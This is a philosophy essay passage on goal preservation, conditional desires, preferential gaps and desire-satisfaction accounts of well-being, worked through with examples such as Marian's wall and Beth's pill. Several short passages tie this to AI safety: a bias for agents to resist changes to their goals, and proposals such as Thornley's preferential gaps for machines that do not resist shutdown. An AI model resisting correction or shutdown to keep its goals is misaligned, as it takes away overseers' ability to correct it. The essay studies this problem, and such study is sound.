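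It is unrealistic to assume that Sia's liking for one world is independent of her liking for another, because an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly. But dropping this assumption doesn't have to weaken the bias. Suppose Sia cares mainly about the prizes and only slightly about whether her desires change, and is as likely to welcome a change as to dislike it. Half the time she prefers B, so she keeps her desires. The other half of the time she will get A anyway, so her choice depends on her slight preference about changing, and she keeps her desires in half of those cases. The probability that she keeps them is now 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

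Sia has even more reason to avoid abandoning her desires altogether. If she wanted nothing, she might pick a prize by tossing a coin. As long as she cares only about the prizes and isn't indifferent between them, a coin toss is always worth less to her now than the prize she prefers. Replacing her desires with a desire for A would at least do no harm in the half of cases where she already prefers A.

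Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that Sia is more likely to make a choice than she would be if all her options were equally likely. The bias is against changing her desires, which isn't quite the same as a bias in favour of keeping them, because if Sia dies, she neither keeps nor changes her desires.

Sometimes an agent can best satisfy her desires by changing them. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. If she protects her present desire by never pressing the left button, she gets nothing she wants. Gallow doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so we can't tell from these results how often such cases would arise. We also can't assume that a real machine's desires would be random, since people would have trained it for some purpose.

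The bias also depends on Sia judging every outcome by her original desires. Suppose she cared only about getting the prize she wanted when she chose. If she kept her desires, she would pick whichever prize she preferred. If she changed them, she would prefer A and pick A. She would get what she wanted either way, so she would have no reason to protect her original desires.

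## Can a preference be conditional on the agent's still having it?

Marian might want the wall to be blue on Tuesday night whether or not she still wants it blue then, or she might want it blue on Tuesday night *if she still wants it blue then*. As long as she goes on wanting it, she will act the same way in either case. If she stops, a half-painted wall is a bad result by Monday's ranking under the first preference, whatever she thinks of it on Tuesday, but it may not matter under the second. With the second preference, she would be a little like Sia, if Sia cared only about getting the prize she wanted when she chose.

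In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes some desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". In his example, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still feels like it then. If she doesn't, she can ignore her earlier desire. Parfit thinks many desires work like this when we expect to enjoy getting the thing or to be upset at missing it, because once we stop wanting it, we no longer stand to feel either.

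### Cancelled desires

Suppose Tom wants to eat, then loses his appetite. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley think his earlier desire is not frustrated if he goes to bed without eating, and not satisfied if he eats anyway to avoid offending his host. This conflicts with the view that a desire is satisfied when its object comes about and frustrated otherwise.

*Desires*, an article published in the journal *Mind* in 2008, argues that a desire relates a person to two propositions, an object and a condition. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied or frustrated depending on whether the object comes about. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. Richard Chappell's blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) explains the article's comparison with a conditional bet, which is called off if its condition isn't met, so nobody wins or loses. A child's desire for Santa to have a nice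 Christmas is cancelled because there is no Santa. A desire for ice cream later, if one still feels like it, is cancelled when the craving fades. On this view, ordinary desires also have a condition, but it always holds.

If the condition were part of what Marian wants, she would want it to be true that, if she still wants the wall blue, it is blue. She could then satisfy this desire just by ceasing to want the wall blue, much as she could make herself means-end coherent by giving up the race. Von Fintel, in *Conditional desires*, distinguishes wanting a conditional to be true from having a restricted desire, which ranks only the cases where the condition holds. For example, Dawn has bet on 8 and 11 at roulette, and if the number is odd, she wants it to be 11. This desire ranks 11 above the other odd numbers but leaves open whether she would like the number to be odd.

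Critics have questioned how many desires are conditional. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that even a desire for Bob to be happy is conditional on its not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell objects that such consequences would outweigh the desire rather than cancel it. He would still want Bob to be happy and would still be sorry if Bob wasn't, but he would want to avoid the deaths more. Bradley replied in a comment that this did seem the better description. Chappell also thinks that someone who wants tea on condition that there is sugar really wants tea *with* sugar, so running out of sugar frustrates the desire. His test is whether going without the thing is in some way bad from the person's own point of view.

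Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, argues that the case of Tom doesn't show that desires need a second proposition, because the argument uses "satisfied" in more than one sense. In one sense, Tom's desire is satisfied if what he wanted happens. In another, it is satisfied if it ends in the normal way, which for hunger means by eating. A pill that took away his hunger wouldn't satisfy it in this second sense. When Tom eats only to please his host, his hunger has already gone, so his desire can be satisfied in the first sense and not the second without contradiction. In McDaniel and Bradley's account, Tom's desire is conditional on his still having it. Shaw notes that the desire he must still have is itself conditional, so they need a more complex analysis to say what the condition is.

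Shaw may well be right about the word "satisfied". But on Monday Marian has to decide whether to become someone who no longer wants a blue wall, and for that she needs to know how she ranks that outcome. Her conditional desire implies only that she prefers a blue wall to a half-painted one if she still wants it blue, not how either compares with losing interest. A comment under Chappell's post makes this point and suggests that someone with a conditional desire may also have to prefer that it be satisfied rather than cancelled.

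### What is a cancelled goal worth?

Suppose again that Marian has an 80% chance of finishing the wall if she keeps her goal. Success is worth 1 and failure 0 by her preferences on Monday, so keeping the goal is worth 0.8. Dropping it is worth *v*, the value she gives on Monday to a Tuesday on which she no longer cares about the wall.

| Value of a cancelled goal (*v*) | Value of keeping the goal | What she has reason to do |
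|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Drop it |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| 0 | 0.8 | Keep it |

In general, she should keep the goal if her chance of success is above *v* and drop it if it is below *v*. So *v* is the chance of success at which she would be indifferent between continuing to want the wall blue and losing interest in it.

A value of 1 would make sense if she wanted only the plain conditional to be true, or if she cared only about never failing to achieve a goal she still had. But then she should drop any goal that she isn't certain to achieve. People don't treat even their most conditional desires this way. Someone who wants ice cream later if she still feels like it, and who is 99% sure of getting it, wouldn't take a pill to kill her appetite just to avoid the 1% risk of wanting it in vain.

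A value of 0 makes losing interest as bad as failing. This is right if Marian wants the wall blue whether or not she keeps wanting it. It could also be right if her desire is like the one for tea with sugar, and she wants to have a blue wall and still like it. In both cases, losing interest leaves her without what she wanted rather than cancelling her desire.

The comparison with a bet suggests a value of *v* between 0 and 1. If an even bet of $10 is called off, the bettor ends up halfway between losing and winning, which corresponds to a *v* of 0.5. Marian would then keep her goal with an 80% chance of success and drop it with a 30% chance. But if the bettor had risked $10 to win $40, calling off the bet would leave her only a fifth of the way up from losing to winning, and *v* would be 0.2. Chappell suggests that a utilitarian could count satisfied desires as good, frustrated ones as bad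 and cancelled ones as neither. This also puts *v* between 0 and 1, but its value depends on how bad frustration is compared with how good satisfaction is.

Setting *v* at 0.8 makes Marian indifferent only while her chance of success is 80%. If a forecast of rain cut her chance to 30%, *v* would have to fall to 0.3 to keep her indifferent. It is hard to see why *v* should fall, because the rain makes no difference to a Tuesday on which she doesn't care about the wall.

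AI safety researchers would like to build machines that neither resist nor seek changes to their goals. One idea is to credit a machine whose goal is changed with whatever value it would otherwise have expected to achieve. But the designers would choose that value because they want to stay in control, not because the machine's own goal supports it.

Marian may be able to say what *v* is for her by imagining her chance of success falling gradually and noticing when she would rather stop wanting the wall blue. But her answer would express a further preference, about whether to keep the first one. She can't work out that answer from the fact that the first preference is conditional.

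### If she doesn't rank it at all

Marian prefers success to failure, but perhaps she doesn't rank losing interest above, below or level with either. Her preferences are then incomplete.

Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) distinguishes the two by slightly improving one option. An agent who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. An agent who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If Marian were indifferent between dropping her goal and an 80% chance of success, a slightly better chance would be enough to make her keep it, but if she has a preferential gap, it might not be.

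If losing interest is unranked against both success and failure, it is also unranked against any chance of success. Suppose Marian has an 80% chance. Certain success is better than that, so if the 80% chance were better than losing interest, certain success would be too, and we have assumed it isn't. An 80% chance is better than certain failure, so if losing interest were better than the 80% chance, it would also be better than failure, which we have assumed it isn't. The same argument works for a 99% chance or a 1% chance. Marian may therefore give up a goal she is almost sure to achieve, or keep one that is almost hopeless.

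That seems too permissive. She might instead have a vaguer *v*, say somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. She should then keep the goal if her chance of success is above 70% and drop it if it is below 30%. In between, she may do either.

Either way, she could make a series of permissible choices that leaves her worse off. Take the more permissive version. On Monday morning she has an 80% chance of success. She drops the goal, which is allowed because she doesn't rank losing interest below that chance. At noon she can take up the same goal again, but she has lost half a day and her chance is now 50%. This is allowed too, because a 50% chance is also unranked against having no goal. She now wants what she wanted that morning, with a worse chance of getting it, and neither step went against a preference. (With the vaguer *v*, the same thing could happen if her chance went from 65% to 35%.)

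Philosophers have used sequences like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The usual version is a money pump, in which an agent swaps A for B, which she doesn't rank against A, and then swaps B for a slightly worse version of A. Thornley replies that the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, if Marian has turned down an 80% chance, she can stay without the goal but can't take it up again at 50%. Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to go against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what choices she will face and she can predict what she will do later.

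In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses a longer series of offers to argue that an agent with a preferential gap is rationally required to accept a worse version of A at the first step, though she could have kept A for free. His reason is that it is irrational to turn down an offer if doing so could lead to something worse and couldn't lead to anything better. He also assumes that what it is rational to do at any point doesn't depend on options that are no longer available. Thornley's policy conflicts with that assumption, since it requires Marian to consider at noon what she turned down in the morning.

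A simpler policy is to swap only for something one strictly prefers. Marian would then never drop her goal, since she doesn't prefer losing interest to an 80% chance. But in a reply under *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley points out that this policy can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose Marian could drop the goal in the morning, take it up again at noon with a friend's help, and then have a 95% chance of achieving it. She would refuse to drop it and so be left with her 80% chance. Thornley proposes another rule, called Caprice, under which the agent compares whole sequences of choices and avoids any that ends worse than another she could have chosen.

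In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves theorems supporting the view that agents with preferential gaps need not choose such sequences. This matters for AI safety because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design machines that don't resist being shut down. A critic of the paper objected that the policy itself fills in the missing preferences. After turning down the 80% chance, Marian will act as if having no goal were better than a 50% chance, although she is supposed to have no ranking of the two. The critic seems right about how she will act. But she would have been free to choose the 50% chance if she had never had a better one, so her choices still don't fit a single complete ranking.

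These replies don't fully cover Marian's case. In the usual money pump, the agent's preferences stay the same. At noon, Marian doesn't care about the wall, so a 50% chance of finishing it is no worse to her than the 80% chance she gave up. A policy of avoiding what she likes less won't stop her from taking up the goal again, unless she goes by the preferences she had that morning. She could choose a whole plan in the morning, but she would need a reason at noon to stick to it. If she can see that she won't have one, the best she can do is allow for that before she drops the goal.

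Incomplete preferences also cause difficulties in single choices between gambles. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that someone who leaves enough trade-offs unranked can't follow two attractive rules at once. One is Independence, which implies that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. The other permits her to prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Marian's three outcomes are too simple to produce this conflict, but it could arise for an agent with several goals it might drop.

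### Meals, children and walls

We can often tell whether a desire is conditional by asking, as Parfit does, whether we want something even if we later stop wanting it. Most people would say no about a particular meal. Someone who books a table at a Thai restaurant for Friday and then stops wanting to go won't think anything has gone wrong if she misses the meal.

A parent who wants her child to be healthy surely wants this even if she later stops caring. If she learned that she was going to stop, she would think the child needed more protection. She may also want to watch the school play, and that desire could well be conditional on her still having it when the day comes. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her goals, her career and the people she loves, but would raise her well-being over her lifetime.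 The essay suggests that taking it could be worse for her if she would rather honour the attachments she has. A parent who refuses such a pill for her child's sake isn't treating her concern for the child as conditional on her continuing to have it.

Less important desires can also be unconditional. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that the feeling won't last and that they will never meet again. He also points out that people who believe death is the end can't make their desires about what happens afterwards conditional on still having them.

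Childhood ambitions are harder to classify. In *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), Chappell discusses a child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up. This desire looks conditional on his still having it as an adult, but Liz Harman suggests that it is unconditional and that the child hasn't thought it through, because he assumes he will still want to be a fireman. Chappell prefers to call it conditional, since that explains why the adult is no worse off for doing something else. If the child has never considered the question, it may not have an answer yet. Parfit had considered it when, from the age of 7 to 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career.

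If Marian wants her wall blue so that she can enjoy looking at it, her desire is probably conditional on her still having that desire, but it probably isn't if she wants the wall blue because her grandmother kept it that way.

It may also matter how Marian stops wanting the wall blue. Parfit thinks that someone who changes his mind about what is worth wanting can usually ignore his earlier desire, but he makes an exception for changes we regard as corruption. Marian might similarly want the wall blue unless she comes to see something wrong with blue. That preference is conditional, but not on her still having it. If she dropped the goal on a whim, or took a pill to be rid of it, the condition would still hold and the half-painted wall would frustrate her Monday preference.

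Even an unconditional desire may not give an agent a reason to act once it has gone. Shaw thinks Parfit's distinction is really about whether a desire can still give anyone a reason after it ends, which conditional desires can't do but others can. If Alice wanted a Bowie song at her funeral, for example, her executor has some reason to play it. But Parfit's wish to be a poet doesn't fit this reading. It was unconditional, yet he thinks most of us would find it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems when he no longer has any desire to. Similarly, if Marian unconditionally wants the wall blue, she has a reason on Monday to protect her goal, but if she loses it anyway, she may have no reason on Tuesday to paint the wall.

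## Is losing an unsatisfied preference as good as satisfying it?

If Marian no longer wants a blue wall on Tuesday, she may have no reason to paint it, but she might still be worse off than if she had wanted the wall blue and painted it. Desire-satisfaction theories of well-being hold that someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, so they ought to settle whether Marian is worse off. But many discussions of these theories rely only on the weaker claim that, other things equal, it is better for someone to have a particular desire satisfied than frustrated. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, calls this claim Better Satisfied than Frustrated. It compares two outcomes in which Marian wants the wall blue, and doesn't cover an outcome in which she doesn't care.

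Better Satisfied than Frustrated can't be used to determine whether someone is better off overall when her desires change, and people gain and lose desires all the time. Someone who learns the cello satisfies her desire to learn it, but she may then want a better cello and a quartet to play in. Hemmerich argues that to judge whether she is better off overall, a theory needs a rule for adding up everything a person wants.

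### Four rules for adding up

Hemmerich sets out four rules. In the formulas below, *d* is the strength of a desire and *s* is how far it is satisfied, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Σ is the sum over all the desires the person has at the time.

| Rule | Well-being at a time |
|---|---|
| Totalism | Σ *ds* |
| Proportionalism | Σ *ds* / Σ *d* |
| Differentialism | Σ *ds* − Σ *d*(1 − *s*) |
| Antifrustrationism | −Σ *d*(1 − *s*) |

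Totalism adds up only satisfied desires. Proportionalism measures the share of a person's desires that are satisfied, weighted by strength. Differentialism subtracts unsatisfied desires from satisfied ones, while antifrustrationism counts only unsatisfied desires, treating them as losses.

Suppose the agent from earlier desires goal A with strength 6 and goal B with strength 4, and she has achieved B but not A.

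| | Totalism | Proportionalism | Differentialism | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 4 | 0.4 | −2 | −6 |
| She satisfies A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| She loses A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| She loses both A and B | 0 | Undefined (0/0) | 0 | 0 |

Under totalism, she gains nothing by losing desire A. Under differentialism, she gains 6 by losing it and 12 by satisfying it, and losing a desire is always worth half as much as satisfying it. Under proportionalism and antifrustrationism, losing A is as good as satisfying it.

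For proportionalism, though, the tie depends on her having no other unsatisfied desires. If she also has a third desire, C, with a strength of 5, and it stays unsatisfied, she scores 10/15 (about 0.67) if she satisfies A but only 4/9 (about 0.44) if she loses it. Antifrustrationism still ties the two outcomes, at −5 each. It is the only one of the four rules on which losing an unsatisfied desire is always as good as satisfying it.

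All four rules need a scale of strength on which 0 means not caring at all. As we saw, a utility function doesn't supply that zero, so the rules assume more about desires than decision theory does about preferences.

Suppose an advertisement makes someone want a car she will never be able to afford. Totalism has the odd result that this does her no harm, because a new unsatisfied desire adds zero to her well-being. Van der Deijl and Brouwer call the opposite view, that gaining an unsatisfied desire is bad for you, the Epicurean intuition. Anyone who shares it should think that losing the desire would do her some good, but it doesn't follow that losing it would do her as much good as getting the car.

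### Fehige's argument and the moral ledger

Fehige argued that, other things equal, a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, he writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, quotes one of his examples, in which we paint the tree closest to Sydney Opera House red and then give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. Kate now has a satisfied preference that she didn't have before, but it is hard to believe that we have done her a favour.

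If that is right, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. Since a satisfied preference is better than a frustrated one, having no preference is also better than having a frustrated one, and by the same amount. On this view, if Kate wants the tree red and it isn't, we can help her equally well by painting the tree or by giving her a pill that removes the wish.

Kate's case is weak evidence for a rule about all preferences, because her new wish has nothing to do with her own life. Some desire theorists count only desires about oneself, so they can agree that the pill does nothing for Kate without accepting antifrustrationism. An example of Parfit's avoids this problem because the desire is about the person's own life. An injection makes someone wake up every morning with a strong desire for more of the same drug, and she can always satisfy this desire at once. Parfit thinks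 this doesn't make her better off.

Other cases count against antifrustrationism. Chris Heathwood, a leading defender of desire-satisfaction theories, thinks we benefit a friend by introducing her to a hobby or a dish that she will come to love. An antifrustrationist could reply that the friend already wanted to enjoy herself, and that the hobby satisfies that older desire. That may be true of many friends, but the reply makes it harder to use the drug case as evidence, since the addict may also have wanted to enjoy herself.

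Peter Singer once tentatively suggested a similar view, using the image of a moral ledger. When someone acquires an unsatisfied preference, we enter a debit, and when she satisfies it, we cancel the debit. Dietz points out that this explains two judgements that otherwise seem to conflict. If a hypnotist makes someone want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the hypnosis doesn't benefit her even if she is going to get the book, because it creates a debit that getting the book only cancels. But once she wants the book, buying it for her does benefit her, because it removes the debit.

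The ledger analogy doesn't by itself show that losing a preference is as good as satisfying it. A bank can clear a loan from its books because the borrower has repaid it or because the bank has written it off, but the bank gets its money back only in the first case. We still have to decide whether Marian losing interest in her wall is more like repayment or a write-off.

The ledger records only debits, so the best possible score is 0. A life full of satisfied desires with one weak unsatisfied desire scores below 0. Hemmerich explains that Singer considered adding a fixed amount, L, to everyone's score, so that a life is worth living as long as its frustrations total less than L. With an L of 20, the agent with A and B would start at 14 and reach 20 by either satisfying A or losing it, so the two outcomes would still be equally good. Singer conceded that the adjustment seems ad hoc. Fehige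 does not make this adjustment and accepts that even a nearly perfect life is worse for the person than never having existed.

The same pessimism affects what antifrustrationists can say about death, which ends all of a person's preferences at once. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that, on antifrustrationism, an early death can still leave someone worse off, for example by frustrating her preferences or ruining her projects. This applies to a novelist who dies halfway through her book, but not to Dietz's carefree teenager, who has no significant desires about the distant future yet would have had many and satisfied most of them.

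Dietz considers other ways to agree with Fehige about the hypnotist without accepting that satisfied desires are never good for us. On the one he finds most promising, a desire doesn't count for someone while they are deciding whether to create it, but it does count for everyone else. A person's life can then go well from your point of view and badly from mine, which is awkward. This view would also be hard to extend to giving up a goal. On Monday night, it is up to Marian whether she will want the wall blue on Tuesday. If we ignored every desire whose survival depends on her choice, we would have to ignore her desire for a blue wall, even though she still has it when she chooses.

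### From three options to two

Another argument for antifrustrationism starts from rational choice. Suppose Marian can finish painting the wall blue, leave it half painted and still want it blue, or leave it half painted and lose interest. Everything else is equal, and we judge each option by the preferences she will have if she takes it.

- If she finishes, she will have a preference about the wall, and no other option would have satisfied it better. She makes no mistake.
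- If she leaves the wall and goes on wanting it blue, she will have a preference that she could have satisfied and didn't. This is a mistake.
- If she loses interest, she will have no preference about the wall for her choice to go against. She makes no mistake.

Suppose that any option Marian may rationally take is better than any option she may not rationally take. Then losing interest in the wall is better than wanting in vain to finish it. Suppose also that how two options compare never depends on which other options are available. Then losing interest is better even when she can't finish the wall.

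The last assumption, that a verdict about one set of options also holds for another, is the doubtful one. If it rains all Tuesday and she can't paint, she can only go on wanting the wall blue or lose interest. Going on wanting it is no longer a mistake, because that preference would do no better if she lost interest. By the reasoning we started with, she may do either.

Buying a theatre ticket works the same way. Paying $30 is a mistake if the next window sells the same ticket for $20, and staying at home needn't be. But it doesn't follow that staying at home is better than paying $30 when the cheaper window is closed.

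An antifrustrationist could reply that how good an outcome is shouldn't depend on the alternatives. This seems right, but the argument began with which choices are mistakes, and whether a choice is a mistake often does depend on the alternatives. We could also decline to rank losing interest against either of the other outcomes, which would leave gaps like those in the last section.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that an absent preference is better than a frustrated one, which is also true under differentialism. The argument favours antifrustrationism because it starts from the claim that Marian makes no mistake by losing interest when she could have finished. That claim comes from judging each outcome by the preferences she would have in it. If we used the preferences she has on Monday, losing interest would be a mistake too.

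### Wanting it on Monday

Another problem is that Fehige compares a satisfied preference with one that doesn't exist, whereas Marian's existed until Monday night. Whether the preference she had on Monday counts depends on how we treat desires about the future.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, describes a standard version of differentialism that measures each period of satisfaction or frustration by the strength of the desire multiplied by the period's duration. On the simple version he discusses, a desire about the future is already satisfied or frustrated while the person has it. If someone wants chocolate cake on their next birthday and will get it, their desire is satisfied today, even if they won't want the cake when it arrives.

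Suppose Marian's desire that the wall be blue by Tuesday night has strength 6, and each day counts as one unit of time. Adding up over both days gives these scores.

| What happens | Differentialism | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|
| She finishes, and wants the wall blue on both days | 12 | 0 |
| She doesn't finish, and wants it blue on both days | −12 | −12 |
| She stops wanting it at midnight on Monday and doesn't finish | −6 | −6 |

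So an antifrustrationist who counts desires as Skow does should think it better for Marian to finish the wall than to give it up. If she gives it up, her Monday desire is still frustrated, and losing interest only avoids a second day of frustration. Only someone who had never wanted a blue wall would score 0 without one.

Skow notes that some desire theorists prefer not to count a desire the person no longer has when the time comes. With that restriction, Marian scores 0 if she loses interest, which antifrustrationists can again see as no worse than finishing. But they then have to explain why Monday's desire stops counting just because she dropped it.

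None of this matters for desires about the present. Someone who has wanted all morning to be warm was equally frustrated that morning whether she gets warm at noon or stops caring. So the fairest test of antifrustrationism is a case involving a desire about the present.

### Beth's pill

Hemmerich gives the example of Beth, who is in prison and strongly wants to be free. She could try to escape through a secret tunnel and would probably succeed. Another prisoner offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire to be free, immediately and forever. Her other desires are about as frustrated in prison as they would be outside.

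If Beth cares only about her own well-being, antifrustrationism favours the pill. Both a successful escape and the pill would remove the frustration, but the pill can't fail. Hemmerich finds this result absurd and thinks none of the other rules has it.

He seems to be wrong about proportionalism. If a failed attempt would leave Beth exactly as she is now, we can use his formulas to calculate how likely she must be to escape for the tunnel to be better than the pill.

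| Rule | The tunnel is better if Beth's chance of escape is |
|---|---|
| Totalism | Above 0 |
| Proportionalism | Above the satisfied share of her other desires |
| Differentialism | Above 1/2 |
| Antifrustrationism | Never high enough (the two are equal if escape is certain) |

Suppose Beth's other desires have a total strength of 100, of which she has satisfied 95, and her desire to be free has a strength of 50. With a 90% chance of escape, the tunnel has an expected score of (95 + 45)/150, or about 0.93. The pill gives her 95/100, or 0.95, so proportionalism implies that she should swallow it.

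These thresholds are also values of *v*, the worth of a cancelled goal in the last section, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. Suppose Hemmerich's formulas can measure Marian's desire and she has an 80% chance of finishing the wall. Under totalism and differentialism, she does better to keep her goal. Under antifrustrationism, she does better to drop it. Under proportionalism, the better choice depends, strangely, on whether more than 80% of her other desires are satisfied.

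An antifrustrationist might say that Beth probably also wants not to have her mind altered by drugs. If her desire to be free has a strength of 6 and the tunnel gives her a 90% chance of escape, the expected frustration from trying the tunnel is 0.6. Even a weak desire to avoid the pill would make the tunnel better, if its strength was above 0.6. But a better pill could remove that desire as well, and antifrustrationism would then imply that she should take that pill.

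Questioning our reaction to the case may be more promising. When we imagine Beth staying in prison, we probably also imagine her bored, badly fed and missing her family, though we are supposed to hold her other frustrations equal. Even so, the objection is hard to dismiss, because Beth wants to be out of prison, and she could easily want this without caring how many frustrated desires she has.

### Wanting freedom or hating prison

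Perhaps Beth doesn't so much want to be free as hate being locked up. Hemmerich allows for aversions by giving them a negative strength. Some philosophers think an aversion is an attitude separate from desire, and others think it is just a desire that something not be the case. If it is a separate attitude, the comparison between losing a preference and satisfying it changes.

Suppose Beth is in prison and has an aversion to it with a strength of −6, along with one satisfied desire with a strength of 4. On totalism, she scores 4 − 6 = −2. If she escapes, the aversion no longer counts against her and she scores 4. If she takes the pill, the aversion is gone and she also scores 4. So even on totalism, losing an aversion is as good as escaping its object.

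Differentialism gives the same three scores if an aversion scores zero when its object is absent. Hemmerich suggests this adjustment because otherwise someone could make herself better off just by forming a strong aversion to eating blue apples. With a similar adjustment, antifrustrationism gives −6 now and 0 after either the pill or an escape.

Proportionalism has the strangest result. It divides by the total strength of her desires and aversions, ignoring minus signs, so an aversion lowers her score even when she has escaped its object. She scores 4/10 if she escapes and 4/4 if she takes the pill, so proportionalism implies that the pill is better for her than a guaranteed escape.

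Losing an aversion is sometimes plausibly as good as getting rid of its object. Someone who has moved in beside a railway may hate the noise of the trains. If she stops minding it, she seems about as well off as if the trains had stopped. This may partly explain why antifrustrationism sounds right for nuisances but wrong for ambitions. Marian's wish could be of either kind. If she just can't stand bare walls, losing that feeling might be as good for her as painting the wall, but if she loves the blue, she has missed something by not having the wall painted.

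### A life with one desire

Hemmerich's other test case is Anna, who is depressed. She has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day, which she does. She scores 1 on proportionalism and 0 on antifrustrationism, the highest possible score on each. If her desire has a strength of 4, she is in the same position as the agent who had A and B and lost A.

Totalism and differentialism both give Anna a score of 4, which is positive but far from the best possible. Hemmerich counts this in their favour. But differentialism can rank Anna above people who seem much better off. Someone with a family, work she likes and many unfulfilled plans may have satisfied desires worth 100 and unsatisfied ones worth 98, which gives her a score of only 2.

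One reply is that few depressed people are like Anna. Many feel terrible and strongly want to stop feeling that way, so antifrustrationism would imply that they are badly off. This may explain most real cases, but it doesn't apply to Anna, who has no such desire. If she also isn't suffering, some people may find it less obvious that she is badly off. Others will agree with Dietz that a person who hardly cares about anything seems to lack something important in life.

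Hemmerich adds that, if antifrustrationism is true, nothing could make Anna better off. She has no unsatisfied desires that could be satisfied or removed, and giving her a new desire would at best leave her no better off. But if a friend got her interested in gardening again, and she then had a garden, we would surely think her life had improved. He expects the same problem for any plausible rule on which new satisfied desires don't benefit a person.

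### Desires that are already satisfied

So we have good reason to want a rule that gives credit for new satisfied desires, as totalism, differentialism and usually proportionalism do. Hemmerich thinks these rules give credit too freely. He calls a desire trivially satisfied if it is already satisfied when the person forms it, such as an adult's desire to live past the age of five.

Suppose the agent with A and B forms this desire, with a strength of 5, for something she already has, and nothing else changes for her. Her totalist score rises from 4 to 9, her proportionalist score from 0.4 to 0.6, and her differentialist score from −2 to 3. Her antifrustrationist score stays at −6.

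People can want something to be true while knowing that it is. For example, they can want their friends to like them while knowing that their friends do. Hemmerich remembers hearing at school of Euler's identity, an equation that links five basic numbers, and wanting it to be true because it was beautiful. It was already true, and he still wants it to be true now that he has learned about its proofs.

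His clearest case is Gertrude, who turns 80 and forms a desire to live past 70. She values a long life for its own sake, and the desire is about herself. She doesn't feel glad or grateful, since those feelings might do her good in another way. It is hard to believe that merely forming this desire improves her life, and harder to believe that her life improves again when she forms a desire to live past 65, then 60, then 55.

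Desire theorists could try to exclude such desires. Heathwood counts only desires for things that genuinely appeal to the person, not mere dispositions to bring them about. This may exclude a desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur, but Euler's identity did appeal to Hemmerich. Others count only the desires that someone would still have if she were fully informed, and Gertrude's desire could pass that test too.

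Another option is to say that trivially satisfied desires don't count. Hemmerich replies with the case of Dorothy, who forms a strong desire to live past 50. Her desire would count if she formed it one second before her 50th birthday, but not if she formed it on the day. We could avoid this by also excluding desires that are almost certain to come true without anyone trying to satisfy them. But suppose Eve badly wants to see her friend Florence. Her desire would count if they had arranged to have coffee, but not if they happened to be in the same train carriage and were bound to meet when they got off. That can't be right either, since she is just as pleased to see Florence on the platform.

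Another reply is that most people don't want to be the kind of person who acquires easily satisfied desires, and that this aversion cancels any gain. Hemmerich doubts that many people have this aversion and says he doesn't have it himself. Even if someone did, enough trivially satisfied desires could outweigh it.

Defenders of desire theories can also accept the result, as they often have for pointless desires. They say that if somebody really loves counting blades of grass, then counting them is good for her. Hemmerich thinks this is easier to accept than the result in his own cases, because the grass-counter is a strange and probably imaginary person. Someone who accepts the result for trivially satisfied desires has to say that *you* would be better off now if you came to want 396 and 575 to add up to 971.

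Hemmerich acknowledges that we could instead take all this as a reason to become antifrustrationists, but rules of both kinds recommend changes that most people would refuse. One example is taking the earlier pill from *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, which changes what a person cares about. Arneson, the man deciding whether to take it, loves his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. Suppose his desires now have a total strength of 100, of which 90 is satisfied. The table gives his present scores and those he would have after taking either of two pills.

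| | Totalism | Proportionalism | Differentialism | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pill (90 satisfied, 10 unsatisfied) | 90 | 0.9 | 80 | −10 |
| A pill for new passions (120 satisfied, 10 unsatisfied) | 120 | 0.92 | 110 | −10 |
| A pill for a small life (20 satisfied, none unsatisfied) | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 |

Totalism and differentialism recommend the pill for new passions, even though he would have to stop loving his family and friends. Antifrustrationism gives him no reason to take that pill but recommends the one for a small life. Proportionalism favours either pill over none, and favours the small-life pill most. An antifrustrationist can at least say that the small-life pill spares him frustrations he would otherwise have had, while the other satisfies desires he would never have had without it. But he would lose nearly everything he cares about to avoid a few disappointments.

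Under all four rules, though, replacing an unsatisfied desire with an equally strong one that is already satisfied is as good as satisfying the original. Suppose the agent with A and B loses A, which she hasn't achieved, and forms an equally strong desire for something that is already the case. She now has satisfied desires with strengths of 6 and 4 and no unsatisfied ones. Her scores are 10, 1, 10 and 0, the same as if she had achieved A. The formulas contain only the strength of each desire and how far it is satisfied, so it makes no difference to her scores whether she changed the world or her desires.

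## Is changing one's desires to fit the world as good as changing the world?

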